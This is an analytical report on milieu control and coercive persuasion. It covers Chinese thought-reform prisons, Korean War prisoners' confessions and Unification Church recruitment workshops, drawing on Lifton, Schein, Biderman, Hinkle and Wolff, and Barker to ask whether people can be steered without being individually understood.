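# Milieu control in cults and coercive groups: steering people through their surroundings without predicting them individually

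## What milieu control is and what it means to steer without predicting a person

Milieu control is the control of a person's surroundings: what they hear, whom they meet and how they spend their days. The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton introduced the term in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), after interviewing people who had gone through political re-education in Communist China, and later writers applied it to religious sects and other closed groups. The practice raises the question of whether a controller, meaning whoever sets the conditions, can steer a person whose reactions the controller cannot predict. A good salesman studies each customer and chooses an argument to suit them, whereas the staff of a re-education camp handle hundreds of people at a time and know few of them well. They put nearly all of them through the same programme, and some still come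 out changed.

### Control of communication

Lifton treats milieu control as the most basic feature of thought reform, the Chinese Communist programme of confession and re-education, and defines it as "the control of human communication". This includes a person's communication with the outside world, meaning everything they see, hear, read, write and express, and what Lifton calls the person's communication with himself, or private reflection. People check what a group tells them by comparing it with what they learn elsewhere and thinking over the difference. A group can weaken this check by cutting off outside information, which leaves members little to compare, and by making them confess every doubt, which soon makes it risky to think one through.

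Lifton writes that milieu control "never succeeds in becoming absolute". In *1984*, George Orwell imagined a screen that watches the viewer. The Chinese authorities relied on other people to listen and report. This reached deeper into a person's life than a screen could, but people also bring in news and opinions from outside. The administrators wanted each person under "full observational control", a phrase that describes watching someone rather than knowing what they will do next.

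Lifton uses "ideological totalism" to mean an extreme creed joined to an all-or-nothing mindset. He names seven further criteria for it: mystical manipulation (staging events so that they seem spontaneous), the demand for purity, the cult of confession, the sacred science (a doctrine nobody may question), loading the language with clichés that cut thinking short, doctrine over person, and the dispensing of existence (deciding who has a right to exist). He meant the list as a standard for judging any environment, and he warned that none meets it completely, while many fairly moderate ones show traces of it.

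### The words "brainwashing" and "cult"

Most English speakers first met thought reform under the name "brainwashing". The word is usually credited to Edward Hunter, an American journalist who had worked in wartime intelligence and afterwards with the CIA. He took it from Chinese informants who used the colloquial *hsi nao*, "wash brain", and put it in a headline in the *Miami News* on 24 September 1950. In *The history of brainwashing*, Pick rightly corrects "coined" to "first popularised". Merriam-Webster's *'Brainwashing'* reproduces a *Times of India* report from 23 January 1950 about a schoolteacher near Shanghai who had to confess in front of an audience that included his own pupils. He ran out of sins after ten minutes, but the organisers kept him confessing for about two hours. Shapiro (2014), in *Antedating of "Brainwashing"*, likewise found that newspapers at the start of 1950 used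 the phrase for publicly confessing one's faults. The Chinese expression is older, and the sinologist Wolfgang Behr traced its history in a 2025 study, which Language Log's *The conceptual origins of "brainwashing"* introduces.

The word began as a name for something people had to do in public. Within a few years it meant a secret technique for taking over anyone's mind. Lifton rejected this image of irresistible power outright. People who use the word this way assume that the method works on anyone the controller picks, which is the claim in question.

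Research on the subject began with prisoners. When the fighting in Korea ended in 1953, the United States Army sent psychiatrists and psychologists, including the psychologist Edgar Schein, to interview returning prisoners of war. Lifton interviewed forty people, Chinese and Western, in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955. Schein, Schneier and Barker (1961), in *Coercive Persuasion*, then studied American civilians who had come out of Chinese prisons, some of whom insisted that they really had been spies. They found no sign that the Chinese had used Pavlov's work on conditioned reflexes, as popular accounts supposed. They replaced the word "brainwashing" with "coercive persuasion", which means unusually intense and prolonged persuasion of people who cannot get away.

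From the 1970s, people also applied this research to new religious groups. In a 1989 preface, Lifton recalled hearing that "deprogrammers", who tried to argue recruits out of these groups, were working from his chapter on totalism. He then heard that leaders of such groups were studying it too, ostensibly to avoid the patterns it described. Scientists argued for a long time over whether "brainwashing" fairly describes what these groups do.

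The word "cult" is also disputed. It comes from the Latin *cultus*, the care or worship owed to a god. Paradis (2023), in *A Genealogy of a Subject Heading*, dates its sinister sense to 1875, when a British newspaper applied it to a secret society with "strange and weird vows". Sociologists also used it as a technical term, which James T. Richardson traces to the German scholar Ernst Troeltsch, but the popular insult gradually replaced that meaning. Around the early 1970s, a number of scholars studying organisations such as the Unification Church and the Church of Scientology switched to "new religious movement" to avoid prejudging whether a group was a social problem. Thomas and Graham-Hyde (2024), in *The C Word*, add that scholars have never agreed on what "cult" means. Depending on the speaker, it can refer to odd beliefs, a domineering leader or a high-control environment. They concede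 that the word can help survivors of abuse describe what happened to them.

The replacement term, "new religious movement", is also a poor fit, since many new religions are harmless and many harmful groups are neither new nor religious. The Jonestown Institute's *Cult, New Religious Movement, or Minority Religion?* instead uses "cult-like behavior", which can occur in a sales team or a college fraternity. "Coercive group" is a narrower term for a group that restricts its members' information, contacts or exit, whatever its beliefs.

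### Information, contacts and routine

A person's milieu reaches them through three channels, and a controller can work on each of them.

Information is the most obvious part of people's surroundings to control. On 27 September 1978 Jim Jones, the leader of the Peoples Temple, read the news aloud to his followers at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana. More than 900 people died there less than two months later. Fielding McGehee, who summarised the recording, notes that Jones seems to have drawn on Soviet or Eastern bloc sources and that he turned items into lessons for the residents. After a report of high unemployment in a San Francisco district, Jones asked whether that made anyone want to go back. After an item about an earthquake in Iran, he said that Guyana had no natural disasters. Jones did not need to know which residents were homesick, because some were bound to be in a settlement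 of Americans far from home, and everybody heard the same broadcast.

One of Lifton's informants, a young intellectual he calls Mr. Hu, experienced control over social contact at a "revolutionary university", which he attended for six months around the time of the Communist victory in 1949. Students lived and studied in groups of ten. The staff moved people between groups to make the best use of "activists", students who pressed the others hardest, and always kept one or two people in Hu's group who could exert a strong influence. Hu had company all day but almost no say in who his companions were, and he knew that one of them was informing on him.

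The same institution also controlled students' routines. Group study filled nearly the whole day, meetings and reading took up the evenings, and students often spent Sunday, nominally free, finishing written examinations of their own conduct. Even the films and dances carried a political message.

Hu's one refuge was the library, which held only Communist literature, so a student who slipped out of the group discussion found more of the same material there. Although the authorities had chosen every book, they could not control what Hu concluded from them. Reading Lenin convinced him that the treatment he hated followed exactly from Communist principles and was not a misapplication of them, and he began to question the whole structure.

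### What a controller may know

A controller could in principle foresee a reaction like Hu's. That would take an *individual model*, a representation of one person accurate enough to predict their responses. Parents sometimes have something like this for their child, within limits.

*General regularities* take much less work to use, because they are true of most people and a controller can apply them to a stranger. The pain of exclusion is a well-measured example. *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) pooled 120 experiments, with 11,869 participants, that used a computer game of catch in which the other players stop throwing the ball to some participants. On measures such as the sense of belonging, excluded players scored on average more than 1.4 standard deviations worse than included ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average excluded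 player did worse than about nine in ten included players. The effect appeared across gender, age and country, although circumstances could make it larger or smaller. These experiments measured hurt feelings and don't show whether hurt people then conform, but a controller who turns a whole group against a dissenter can count on it hurting. Lifton similarly says that people differ only in degree in how easily they feel guilt and shame, so the authorities could use both on everyone.

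*Monitoring* means watching what a person does and reacting afterwards. A teacher who gives a spelling test every Friday and has those who fail retake it on Monday does not need to predict who will fail. At the revolutionary university, each class of a hundred students had a head and three cadres, the lower-level officials who did the daily work of reform. These four could not know a hundred people intimately, so they relied on the leaders of the class's ten groups, who met a cadre at least once a day and reported on every member's attitude and progress. When a report showed someone holding back, the cadres applied more pressure.

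These kinds of knowledge overlap somewhat. A recruiter who learns that a newcomer is lonely and offers friendship is tailoring the approach to a fact about this person, but is still relying on what lonely people generally want. Monitoring also leaves records, and enough of them might add up to a model of the individual. Before graduating, each student at the revolutionary university had to write a life history of about 5,000 to 25,000 characters, starting two generations back, which stayed in the student's file permanently.

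In Hu's case, the cadres' use of all this looks more like following a checklist. They pressed him to denounce his father, applying a general rule about intellectuals. One cadre explained that intellectuals nearly always came from wealthy families, which were anti-Communist, so an intellectual's reform depended on denouncing his father. The cadre did not know that Hu had just received two letters from home reporting that his father had been publicly denounced and imprisoned, and had lost the family's property. Hu told nobody. The pressure came at a very bad time for the cadres' purposes, and Hu came to see himself and his father as victims of the same enemy. He told this story after he had fled China, and Lifton suspected him of dramatising at least one other episode, so the details deserve some caution. Still, the story is a fair example of controllers watching a person closely but failing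 to predict how he would react.

This report tests the claim that general regularities and monitoring are enough to steer people, without a model of each individual. The claim would fail if standard programmes changed hardly anyone, or if they changed people only where a perceptive interrogator or recruiter had first understood each person's psychology.

### What counts as success

Whether the claim holds depends on what "steer" means, because a controller can get one result without another. *Compliance* is doing or saying what the controller demands, whether or not the person believes it. *Belief change* is a change in what the person privately holds true, tested by whether it lasts once the pressure ends. *Retention* is the person staying in the group.

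People can comply without believing, as prisoners of war in Korea did. Schein and colleagues report that the Chinese obtained a good deal of collaboration by breaking up the prisoners' social structure, though the indoctrination largely failed and most of the collaboration involved no ideological change. Belief can also outlast the wish to stay. Hu still believed in the Communist movement in general for some time after he began to feel trapped by his own re-education. Members may also stay without believing if leaving would mean losing their home, their work and all their friends. Belief is harder to establish than compliance or staying, for outsiders and sometimes for the members themselves. When Lifton asked Hu how much of his final confession he had believed while writing it, Hu could not say.

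There are also two ways to judge a procedure. One is its *yield*, the share of people exposed to it who end up where the controller wants them. The other is its reliability with one chosen person. The two can differ widely. Suppose a group runs a three-month residential course for 200 people, and a year later 50 of them believe the doctrine and live with the group. If the group wanted 50 members, the course has worked. Its organisers can plan next year's housing around a yield of one in four without knowing who will stay. If people respond independently, any ten newcomers will produce at least one convert about 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). Now suppose the group wants one particular person, a widow named Clara with a large house. Based on the same yield, the course will probably fail to convert her.

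Putting Clara through the course again is less likely to work than it was the first time, because her first failure is evidence that she is the kind of person on whom it does not work. If each attempt had an independent one-in-four chance, three attempts would succeed at least once 58 per cent of the time. In the extreme case, where a quarter of people always respond and the rest never do, repetition gains nothing, and it can also do harm. China put its intellectuals through repeated waves of thought reform, and Lifton judged that the programme was most effective around 1951 or 1952, after which enthusiasm gave way to coercion and many people withdrew into passivity.

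Monitoring improves the odds somewhat, since the controller can see that one approach has failed and try another. With enough time, trial and error might partly substitute for a model of the individual. But Clara has to stay while the group experiments on her, and a prison can keep her there far more easily than a weekend retreat can. The cadres spent six months on Hu, trying friendly talks, then the prospect of a Party career, then threats of public humiliation. He gave them an acceptable confession, but within months he had crossed the border into Hong Kong.

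## Interviews with released prisoners: how thought reform worked in Chinese prisons

In the early 1950s the Chinese authorities kept Western civilians in "detention houses" for between one and five years, which gave officials and fellow prisoners time to work on their opinions by trial and error. Psychiatrists and social scientists interviewed many of these people after their release, along with servicemen who had been held captive in Korea. Much of what outsiders know about thought reform in prison comes from these interviews.

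### Whom the researchers interviewed

Lifton's forty informants included twenty-five Western former prisoners, thirteen of them missionaries. The other fifteen were Chinese intellectuals, many of whom had left the mainland because they had reacted badly to thought reform. He met the Westerners within days of their release, before they had time to rework their stories, and usually spent fifteen to twenty hours with each. Three or four years later he visited many of them again in Europe and America.

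Schein and colleagues interviewed fifteen American civilians three to five years after their return. They looked for people who had felt the full force of the programme in prison and had either changed under it or held out. Because they chose people at these extremes, their interviews could not establish how often the programme worked, and they gave no success rate.

Two further studies drew on military prisoners. Biderman's *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War* covered the 235 Air Force men whom the Chinese returned after the Korean armistice, about half of whom had direct experience of attempts to extort a false confession. Biderman worked for the Air Force's research centre, which had interviewed the men at length. Hinkle and Wolff's *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination of "Enemies of the State"* (1956) covered both soldiers and civilians.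 The two physicians, who advised the United States Department of Defense, examined newly released prisoners, followed some for months, and added information from experts they could not name. Their description of these sources does not include the number of people.

### From arrest to the shared cell

Practice differed between prisons, and Hinkle and Wolff thought it much less standardised than the Soviet system the Chinese had adapted. In the large city prisons, thought reform usually began with a sudden arrest and a charge too broad to answer, such as "crimes against the people". Sometimes the police told the prisoner only that he knew why he was there. If they wanted a lot of information from him, they put him alone in a small bare cell, where guards decided when he ate, slept and used the latrine, and often made him sit rigid on his bunk all day. Less important prisoners might go straight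 into a shared cell.

Interrogations took place mostly at night. The interrogator raised the pressure until the prisoner could hardly bear it, suddenly offered tea, cigarettes and sympathy, and then started again. Throughout, he demanded a confession but left the prisoner to work out what to confess.

Lifton describes the interrogation of a French physician he calls Dr. Vincent, who had practised in China for twenty years. On his first night in custody, Vincent answered questions for ten hours and protested his innocence, and the judge ordered handcuffs and ankle chains. The next night he invented an American spy ring. The judge asked for details, found them inconsistent, and sent him away. On the third night, Vincent began recounting every conversation he could remember having with friends and associates during his time in China.

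Vincent went on rewriting his confession for three years. After about two months, officials began to teach him the "people's standpoint", in which news, information and intelligence are all the same thing. He had once mentioned to an American correspondent that the Communist army's artillery was horse-drawn, and he now had to confess to passing on military intelligence. Because he had told an acquaintance the price of shoes, he also had to confess to passing on economic intelligence. A year later the judge picked eight "crimes" from the mass of material, nearly all of it distorted from real events. In the third year the judge had him produce a shorter and more convincing version, which he signed in front of photographers and a film crew.

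Between interrogations, Vincent shared a cell eight feet by twelve with eight Chinese prisoners, all further along in their own reform. Hinkle and Wolff describe cells of about the same size, in which the sleepers covered the whole floor. Formal lectures on Marxist texts could take up 56 hours a week. After a lecture, the cellmates discussed it until everyone had reached the same understanding, and the others attacked anyone who kept quiet or merely parroted the lecturer. In self-criticism sessions, each man went through his past and present faults, and he also had to criticise the others specifically and forcefully.

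In a "struggle", the harshest of these sessions, the cellmates stood around one prisoner and shouted at him to confess, sometimes for hours. They often did this when he came back from an interrogation that had gone badly. Prison staff kept the cell's leader informed about the case, and once the interrogator had what he wanted, the cellmates eased off too. They joined in partly because zeal counted towards their own release, though some sincerely believed they were helping.

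Schein and colleagues consider the group cell central to the Chinese method. The Chinese wanted to reform the prisoner and relied mainly on other prisoners to do it, whereas the Soviet police isolated a prisoner to break his resistance, extracted a confession and then disposed of him.

### Eight changes to a prisoner's surroundings

Biderman grouped the ways captors made airmen comply into eight methods. In nearly all of them, the captor changes the prisoner's living conditions.

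| Method | What changed around the prisoner |
|---|---|
| Isolation | He had no company but the interrogator, or only a small group cut off from everyone else |
| Monopolising perception | A barren cell, darkness or bright light and monotonous food left him little to attend to except what the captor supplied |
| Exhaustion | He had too little food and sleep, and long sessions of questioning or forced writing |
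| Threats | Captors spoke of death, endless isolation, never going home, or harm to his family |
| Occasional indulgences | Favours came and went, and partial compliance earned a reward |
| Showing "omnipotence" and "omniscience" | Interrogators behaved as though they decided everything and already knew everything |
| Degradation | He lived in filth, without privacy, among insults |
| Trivial demands | Guards enforced minute rules |

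Biderman inferred the purpose of each method from its effect on the prisoners, and he suspected that the captors saw their own actions differently. He also found that none of the methods were new, since police and inquisitors had used them for centuries.

A captor can use almost all of these methods on a stranger. To threaten a man's family, he needs to know that the man has one, but not how the man feels about it. He can also pretend to know things about a prisoner that he may not know. Vincent's judge told him that the government knew all about his crimes and was only waiting for him to admit them. A prisoner who believes this searches his own past for whatever he thinks the government has found.

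### The prisoner works out what the captors want

According to Biderman, the Chinese used much the same methods whether they wanted military information, help with propaganda or a false confession, and some prisoners were treated the same way when their captors seemed to want only obedience. Hunger and isolation make a man more willing to comply, but he can't learn from them what he is supposed to do. Biderman therefore separates inducing compliance from shaping it, which he treats as a kind of teaching. The interrogator had to teach "without making his lessons explicit", because the system required its officials to maintain the fiction that the crimes were real.

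An airman in this position had to discover what he was supposed to have done, invent a detailed account of it from largely irrelevant events in his own life, and make it agree with stories that other prisoners were inventing separately. He also had to learn how Communists thought a repentant American war criminal would talk. One man's case lasted two years. Biderman warns against counting every failure to confess as resistance, because some men could not tell what their captors wanted. Finally understanding this was one of the few satisfactions of captivity for many of them.

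Lifton's fullest example is an Italian priest he calls Father Luca. The judge asked how Luca had met another missionary, Father C, and rejected the true answer, that they had met in Peking. He left Luca sitting on the floor with his legs chained and his handcuffs cutting into his wrists. Luca concluded that he could only escape this by guessing "what they really want", and said that he and Father C had met in Europe after the war. The judge was still displeased. Then an assistant handed him something that looked like a photograph. Luca decided that it must be a picture of himself with some Chinese priests in Rome in 1939, that the Communists meant to present Father C as a Vatican spy, and that a meeting in Rome would suit them. He said that he and Father C had met there, and the judge let him stand up.

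In this scene the prisoner does the predicting that people usually attribute to the manipulator. Luca guessed what the judge believed, used that guess to predict which answer would please him, and revised the answer when it failed. The judge only had to recognise an answer he liked.

Luca's cellmates then built on what he had told the judge. They reasoned that he must have done something for Father C, probably writing, since he knew foreign languages. They asked him what a man who writes letters for an organisation is called. Luca himself supplied the word "secretary", and for a time he was convinced that he had written two or three such letters. He also confessed to hiding a radio transmitter in a place he called "Ironwall Street", but the next day the judge said he could not find the street on the map. Evidently nobody had written the story in advance. Four months after the arrest, the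 judge told Luca to start again and tell only the truth. He remarked that Luca probably did not even know a certain L., although Luca had earlier been put in chains partly because he was reluctant to admit a connection with L.

Lifton calls the resulting state of mind the *psychology of the pawn*. A person who cannot escape forces stronger than himself puts all his effort into adapting to them. He becomes sensitive to cues and skilled at anticipating what will be asked of him, and he joins in manipulating others. If this is right, a controller can steer people he does not understand, provided they cannot leave and can see what pleases him, because they will predict what he wants.

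Leaving prisoners to guess what to confess was a slow way to get a signature. Biderman wrote that the North Koreans, who had not yet adopted the Chinese approach, extorted false confessions from airmen "more quickly and economically". He thought the Chinese would also have done better to combine the standard pressures with explicit demands. The guessing was therefore unnecessary for compliance, but Lifton thinks it mattered for belief, because a man who makes a confession out of his own memories and fantasies becomes committed to it. Vincent said that under constant pressure to see himself as a criminal, "your invention becomes a reality." Two cases make this plausible, but Luca's also shows how fragile such convictions could be. He retracted his three main inventions as soon as the judge invited him to, but the cell chief refused to write the retraction down.

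### How well the captors knew their prisoners

The Chinese authorities also worked hard to learn about individual prisoners. They had prisoners write and rewrite their life stories, which interrogators examined in detail and cellmates later used to criticize them. Vincent's cellmates wrote down his words, movements and expressions, and the cell chief reported on him every day to prison officials, who gave the chief instructions.

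Interrogators also varied their approach. Hinkle and Wolff describe them using different arguments on lifelong Communists, idealists with socialist sympathies, and religious people with a strong sense of sin. Interrogators who dealt with priests often learned a good deal of Christian theology. Writing about the Soviet police, whose forms of argument the Chinese shared, Hinkle and Wolff say that prisoners nearly always accepted the "way out" they were offered if the pressure was long and intense enough and the interrogator could adjust his persuasion properly. The second condition suggests that a standard programme is not enough.

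Much of this activity was monitoring. The cell chief's reports let officials see whether Vincent was giving way and press harder if he was not. Cellmates were good at spotting pretence and had names for it, such as "finding a loophole" and "spreading a smoke screen". Prisoners who had been through the same sessions would know the usual evasions without needing any special insight into the newcomer.

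Instructors could adapt their arguments to a type of man by relying on what was generally true of a narrower group, such as missionaries. One instructor asked a priest whether man should serve others, and the priest agreed. The instructor then asked who made his bed and swept his floor at the mission, and the answer was his servant. The exchange hurt the priest, and it would have hurt almost any missionary who kept a servant. Luca found another argument the hardest to answer. When he pointed to the good that missionaries had done, his critics replied that kindness gave Chinese people a favourable view of foreigners and so helped imperialism. This sounded worse the kinder a missionary had been, but the critics could use it without knowing how kind he was.

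The "case analyst" comes closest to having a model of an individual prisoner. Lifton reports that a particular instructor might take charge of one prisoner, keep all his records and talk with him many times in private. Officials came to know the man's psychological strengths and weaknesses well and used them effectively. Perhaps some of these instructors could foresee how their prisoner would respond. In Luca's case, though, the approach seems closer to learning his concerns from him and then answering them. After an angry scene about religion, Luca requested a meeting with a prisoner who worked for the authorities and had once questioned him gently in Italian. Luca told him that he was grieving over his injured body, that he was worried about Catholic girls who had been beaten at school, and that he doubted China had religious freedom. A month later the man came back with a reply to these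 points, conceding that the judge had lost his temper and comparing the new China favourably with seventeenth-century England and revolutionary France. This skilfully tailored reply impressed Luca deeply.

Elsewhere the officials misjudged the prisoners. Interrogators pressed false and even absurd charges, which made prisoners balk at confessing and later retract their confessions. Hinkle and Wolff attribute the interrogators' insistence on these charges to ignorance and ineptitude. Luca eventually revealed a code that he and other priests used in their letters, which he had kept secret even when he was most confused, but the judge treated it as unimportant.

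A comparison between Korea and China's civilian prisons suggests that knowing individual prisoners better may have made indoctrination more successful. According to Hinkle and Wolff, the captors in Korea prepared files on individual prisoners much less thoroughly than the prisons in China did, and many of their lecturers were absurdly ignorant about America. The indoctrination in Korea was also much less successful. But the civilian prisons also had years to work with and small cells where nobody could avoid taking part, and some of their inmates had liked Communist ideas before their arrest. Biderman's remark that the captors' success with airmen "tripled with experience" is also ambiguous, because the captors may have learned what works on airmen in general or become better judges of individual men.

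A model of each prisoner would plainly have helped interrogators predict who would give in. Some men held out for months against brutal treatment, while others gave way at little more than a threat. Air Force researchers found no correlation between resistance and rank, education, religion, home region, length of service or whether a man was a regular or a reservist, so knowing these facts would not have helped an interrogator predict who would resist. Hinkle and Wolff believed that resistance depended on highly personal matters of motive, values and character.

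### What the captors got

Hinkle and Wolff report that interrogators in North Korea pressed 78 aviators to confess, mostly to germ warfare, and that 38 did so. Biderman distrusted such counts because the word "confessed" covers too many different responses. His scale of responses has more than twenty steps. Near the middle are men who wrote a confession but would not sign it, men who planted obvious contradictions, and men who bargained for a lesser crime. Wherever the pressure was persistent and intense, the outcome fell in this middle range, so it would be true to say either that all the men resisted or that all complied. Only a few went through the complete programme, partly because the war ended and partly, Biderman presumed, because the Chinese were short of trained interrogators. None of those few behaved like the captors' ideal "repentant criminal".

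Schein and colleagues found that prisoners of war in general collaborated more than they converted. Hinkle and Wolff attribute much of the damage to the captors' planting informers among the prisoners and removing their natural leaders. Men who cannot trust their neighbours and have nobody to follow do not organise resistance. The captors could identify a leader by watching whom the others listened to, without needing to know what the rest thought.

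Twenty-one American prisoners refused to go home, and the public took this as the clearest proof of brainwashing. Hinkle and Wolff found that few had any real interest in Communism. Most were known to their fellow prisoners as informers or collaborators and expected to face charges in the United States, while the Chinese promised them an education and a better living. Going home had become very risky for these men, partly because of what their captors had led them to do. Some went home after all when life in China fell short of the promises.

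Belief changed much less often. The Soviet Union ran lectures, discussion groups and informers in its camps for German prisoners during the Second World War, but Hinkle and Wolff estimate that only about 10 per cent of the Germans developed any sympathy for Communism. Many more cooperated to get better treatment. Even the 10 per cent figure may overstate the programme's effect, since Germany had a large Communist party before Hitler and some of these men were probably sympathetic before their capture.

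In the Chinese civilian prisons, where the programme was most intense, Lifton and Schein's group each found a few people who seemed to have been converted. Hinkle and Wolff studied several such people closely and found that they had similar backgrounds. Before their arrest, they had rebelled against their parents' way of life and had few friends and no settled place in their home countries. They sympathised with the oppressed, spoke fluent Chinese and had chosen to stay on after the revolution. Most already found socialist ideas attractive. Hinkle and Wolff conclude that years of pressure had temporarily persuaded them to commit to beliefs they were already inclined towards.

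On this reading, the prisons did convert some people, but much of their effect was to separate prisoners who were already receptive from those who were not. Every prisoner went through the same programme, and it worked on those whose lives had prepared them for it, whether or not the officials knew who they were. This reading would be better supported if we knew how many prisoners with the same background did not convert. Hinkle and Wolff listed the shared traits after the fact, and rootless, idealistic expatriates were probably common among Westerners who stayed in China after 1949.

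### What lasted after release

Lifton met Vincent five days after Vincent crossed into Hong Kong. At dinner with a retired Chinese merchant, Vincent mistook his host for a Communist judge and went through his crimes in order, admitting his guilt. The next morning he wrote to his wife that it had been cruel to make a criminal of him, and at lunch with some Jesuits he denied everything. He understood that he admitted guilt when he felt unsafe and denied it when he felt safe.

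Ordinary facts then began to change his views. He saw a new steamer from his own country in the harbour, which did not fit the teaching that the country was an American colony. Another foreigner told him that meat was scarce in north China because so much food was going to the Soviet Union, though he had read in prison that the Soviet Union had plenty. For a while he was drawn back to the prison's outlook and longed for the discussions in the cell, where every problem had a solution and people did not waste an evening on drinks. By the time he left for Europe, he described his captors as cruel and said he had agreed with them out of fear.

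Hinkle and Wolff observed the same course in other prisoners. Newly released people talked to friends, read back issues of magazines and compared what they found with what their captors had taught them. Within months, most had returned to roughly their earlier beliefs. Even the apparent converts were openly pro-Communist for several months at most, and most then went back to a mild intellectual sympathy and a middle-class life. This is what we would expect if the beliefs they learned in prison depended on the absence of contrary information.

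Thought reform sometimes produced conversions that lasted after release. Hinkle and Wolff acknowledge that a small proportion of converts, especially the most susceptible, underwent long-lasting or even permanent change. Schein and colleagues based their whole analysis on a very small number of Americans in whom they saw extensive and lasting changes in belief years after their return home. Lifton's account of his follow-up visits has a chapter on a priest he calls "the Converted Jesuit". None of these samples can establish how often thought reform produced a lasting conversion.

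### The limits of prisoners' accounts

Everyone interviewed for these studies had got out, so the accounts exclude prisoners who died. Biderman knew of one airman who died during an attempt to make him confess, and there may have been others. Lifton's Chinese informants were mostly refugees, and people who were content with the result of thought reform had less reason to go to Hong Kong and speak to an American psychiatrist.

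Those who did talk had reasons to distort their accounts. A returning American who had collaborated might face charges, so he had reason to say he had only pretended. Vincent, by contrast, began by asking Lifton whether he was on the people's side or the imperialists'. Some prisoners' memories were also unreliable. Luca was certain that another priest had been in the next cell and that he had once coughed to let him know he was there. A year later he confessed to the cough as bad behaviour. He learned only in Hong Kong that the other priest had never been in prison. Lifton's early interviews left his subjects less time to reshape their experiences in memory, which he found many had done by his later visits. Schein's group, which interviewed people after three to five years, asked readers to treat its conclusions as hypotheses.

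The interviews are limited as evidence of whether captors modeled prisoners individually, because a prisoner sees what an interrogator does but not the file or what the interrogator told his superiors to expect. Luca might have struggled to tell an official who predicted his every move from one who found the right approach by accident. The captors' visible mistakes are good evidence that they often understood prisoners poorly, but weaker evidence that this understanding played no part when they succeeded.

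The interviews also cannot separate the effects of persuasion from those of violence. Interrogators in Luca's prison sent in guards who broke his back, and for months he needed his cellmates' help to urinate. Hinkle and Wolff describe the treatment of the aviators in North Korea as strikingly brutal, with beatings, mock firing squads and confinement in small boxes. Biderman, writing about overlapping events, says that physical violence was rarely part of a systematic effort to get a confession, and that attempts which included it were especially likely to fail. These accounts may both be right, since captors often turned violent out of exasperation with men who were already refusing. If so, the failures do not prove that violence was useless. Biderman thought that constant fear of violence did much to make men comply, and he reported that returning prisoners remembered forced standing, sometimes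 for days, as the most excruciating torture.

The other methods relied on imprisonment. Captors had years to reject one confession after another, prisoners could not read newspapers that might have contradicted the lectures, and a man whose cellmates despised him still had to sleep beside them. None of the civilians in these prisons went through the lectures, group criticism and rewriting of confessions while free to go home at night, so we cannot tell from their accounts how much those methods would have achieved without imprisonment.

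## Counts of who joined and who left: recruitment to the Unification Church

Guests at the Unification Church's residential courses heard lectures every day and had members beside them almost constantly, but they were free to go home, and most did. Their choices give some idea of what lectures, constant company and a full timetable can achieve when people are not imprisoned.

Sun Myung Moon founded the Unification Church in Seoul in 1954, and its members believe he is the Messiah. It became well known in America and Europe in the early 1970s, when young converts left college or gave up careers to sell flowers and hand out tracts, sometimes for 18 hours a day. The public called them "Moonies". Opponents told worried parents that the church used techniques nobody could resist or undo. Some parents paid deprogrammers to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they renounced the faith.

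### A sequence that outsiders could count

The church put newcomers through a fixed series of courses. *State Leader's Conference Directions*, an internal church text, lists workshops of 3, 7, 21 and up to 70 days. Church leaders told members that the number of people they brought to each workshop affected their own salvation, and that everyone should aim for 84 disciples.

This routine made it possible to measure what share of the people who started a programme went on to join. That requires a list of everyone who started, including those who lost interest on the second day. The psychiatrists who interviewed released prisoners had no such list for the Chinese prisons.

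Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, studied the church's British members. Barker (2011), in *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, recalls that a young member asked whether she would like to study the movement, and that settling the terms took about two years. She insisted on independent funding and on a complete list of British members, so that she could choose interviewees at random. The church feared that the list might reach deprogrammers, so it gave her dates of birth and joining but only partial names. Her interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She also gave questionnaires to members and control groups, and lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. Field's catalogue entry, in *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church*, lists survey data on 224 British members, 217 people who had attended workshops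 and 1,621 who had applied to attend them.

### A weekend at Camp K

In the early 1980s, an American anthropologist studying deprogramming walked into the church's building in San Francisco on a Friday evening, pretending to be a schoolteacher who had wandered in. The members told her at once that it was Moon's church, showed her a videotape about him, and had her sign a release before taking her to Camp K, their training camp in the mountains.

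Earlier recruits in the area had often learned much less. According to The New York Review of Books, Chris Edwards signed up for an extra week at the church's farm in Boonville, and then for three more, while nobody told him who ran it. *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984), a review of Barker's book *The Making of a Moonie*, reports that 18 per cent of American members said they realised only after joining that it was Moon's church.

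The anthropologist, who was watching for hunger and lack of sleep, got up at half past eight or nine and ate three meals a day, plus snacks. Each day had three lectures of an hour or an hour and a half, and everyone sang cheerful songs to a guitar before and after them. Guests spent the rest of the time on volleyball, group discussions and a talent show. Members praised her constantly, a practice known as "love bombing". Guests had little time alone at such weekends, and Sexton writes that members never left them by themselves. Barker, who also stayed at Camp K, recalls in *The Unification Church* (2018) that guests had to recount their dreams before breakfast each morning, and that their hosts then told them what the dreams really meant.

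On Saturday evening, the members of each small group took turns saying what they had liked best about the day. The anthropologist had liked the volleyball, but the people before her had named the lecture on Moon or the film about the church. She worried that volleyball would make her sound shallow, so she said she had enjoyed meeting so many nice people. Nobody had told her what to say. Like Father Luca with his judge, she worked out which answer would please, though she risked only a moment's embarrassment.

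Her hosts knew little about her, and some of what they knew was false. The member looking after her said that he used to be a schoolteacher too, and she saw through his attempt to bond with her. But she had also told the group, truthfully, that she liked to dance, so they urged her to choreograph their number for the talent show. She did it in about five minutes, and at least a dozen people told her how great it was. She thought the dance was silly and recognised the praise as a technique, but she enjoyed it. By Sunday she had grown attached to two of the women and felt guilty about deceiving them. When a friend who had once belonged to the church picked her up, she asked the friend to remind her what was so bad about it.

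The weekend had not changed her beliefs, and she did not join, but it had made her like the members. They needed to know only one fact about her to achieve this, and she had volunteered it, so the tailoring was very limited.

Other courses were stricter. A Columbia University student who took a seven-day course at the church's seminary in Barrytown, New York, in 1975 was supposed to talk only to his "buddy", a long-standing member. Within two days he was doubting convictions he had held since age thirteen. Then he began slipping out of the dormitory at night to smoke, which was against the rules, and met four other men doing the same. They compared their doubts, and two days later they openly refused to continue with the buddy system. As far as he knew, none of the five joined. When he wanted to leave, members promised to call a taxi but never did, and his backpack disappeared until he threatened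 to sue.

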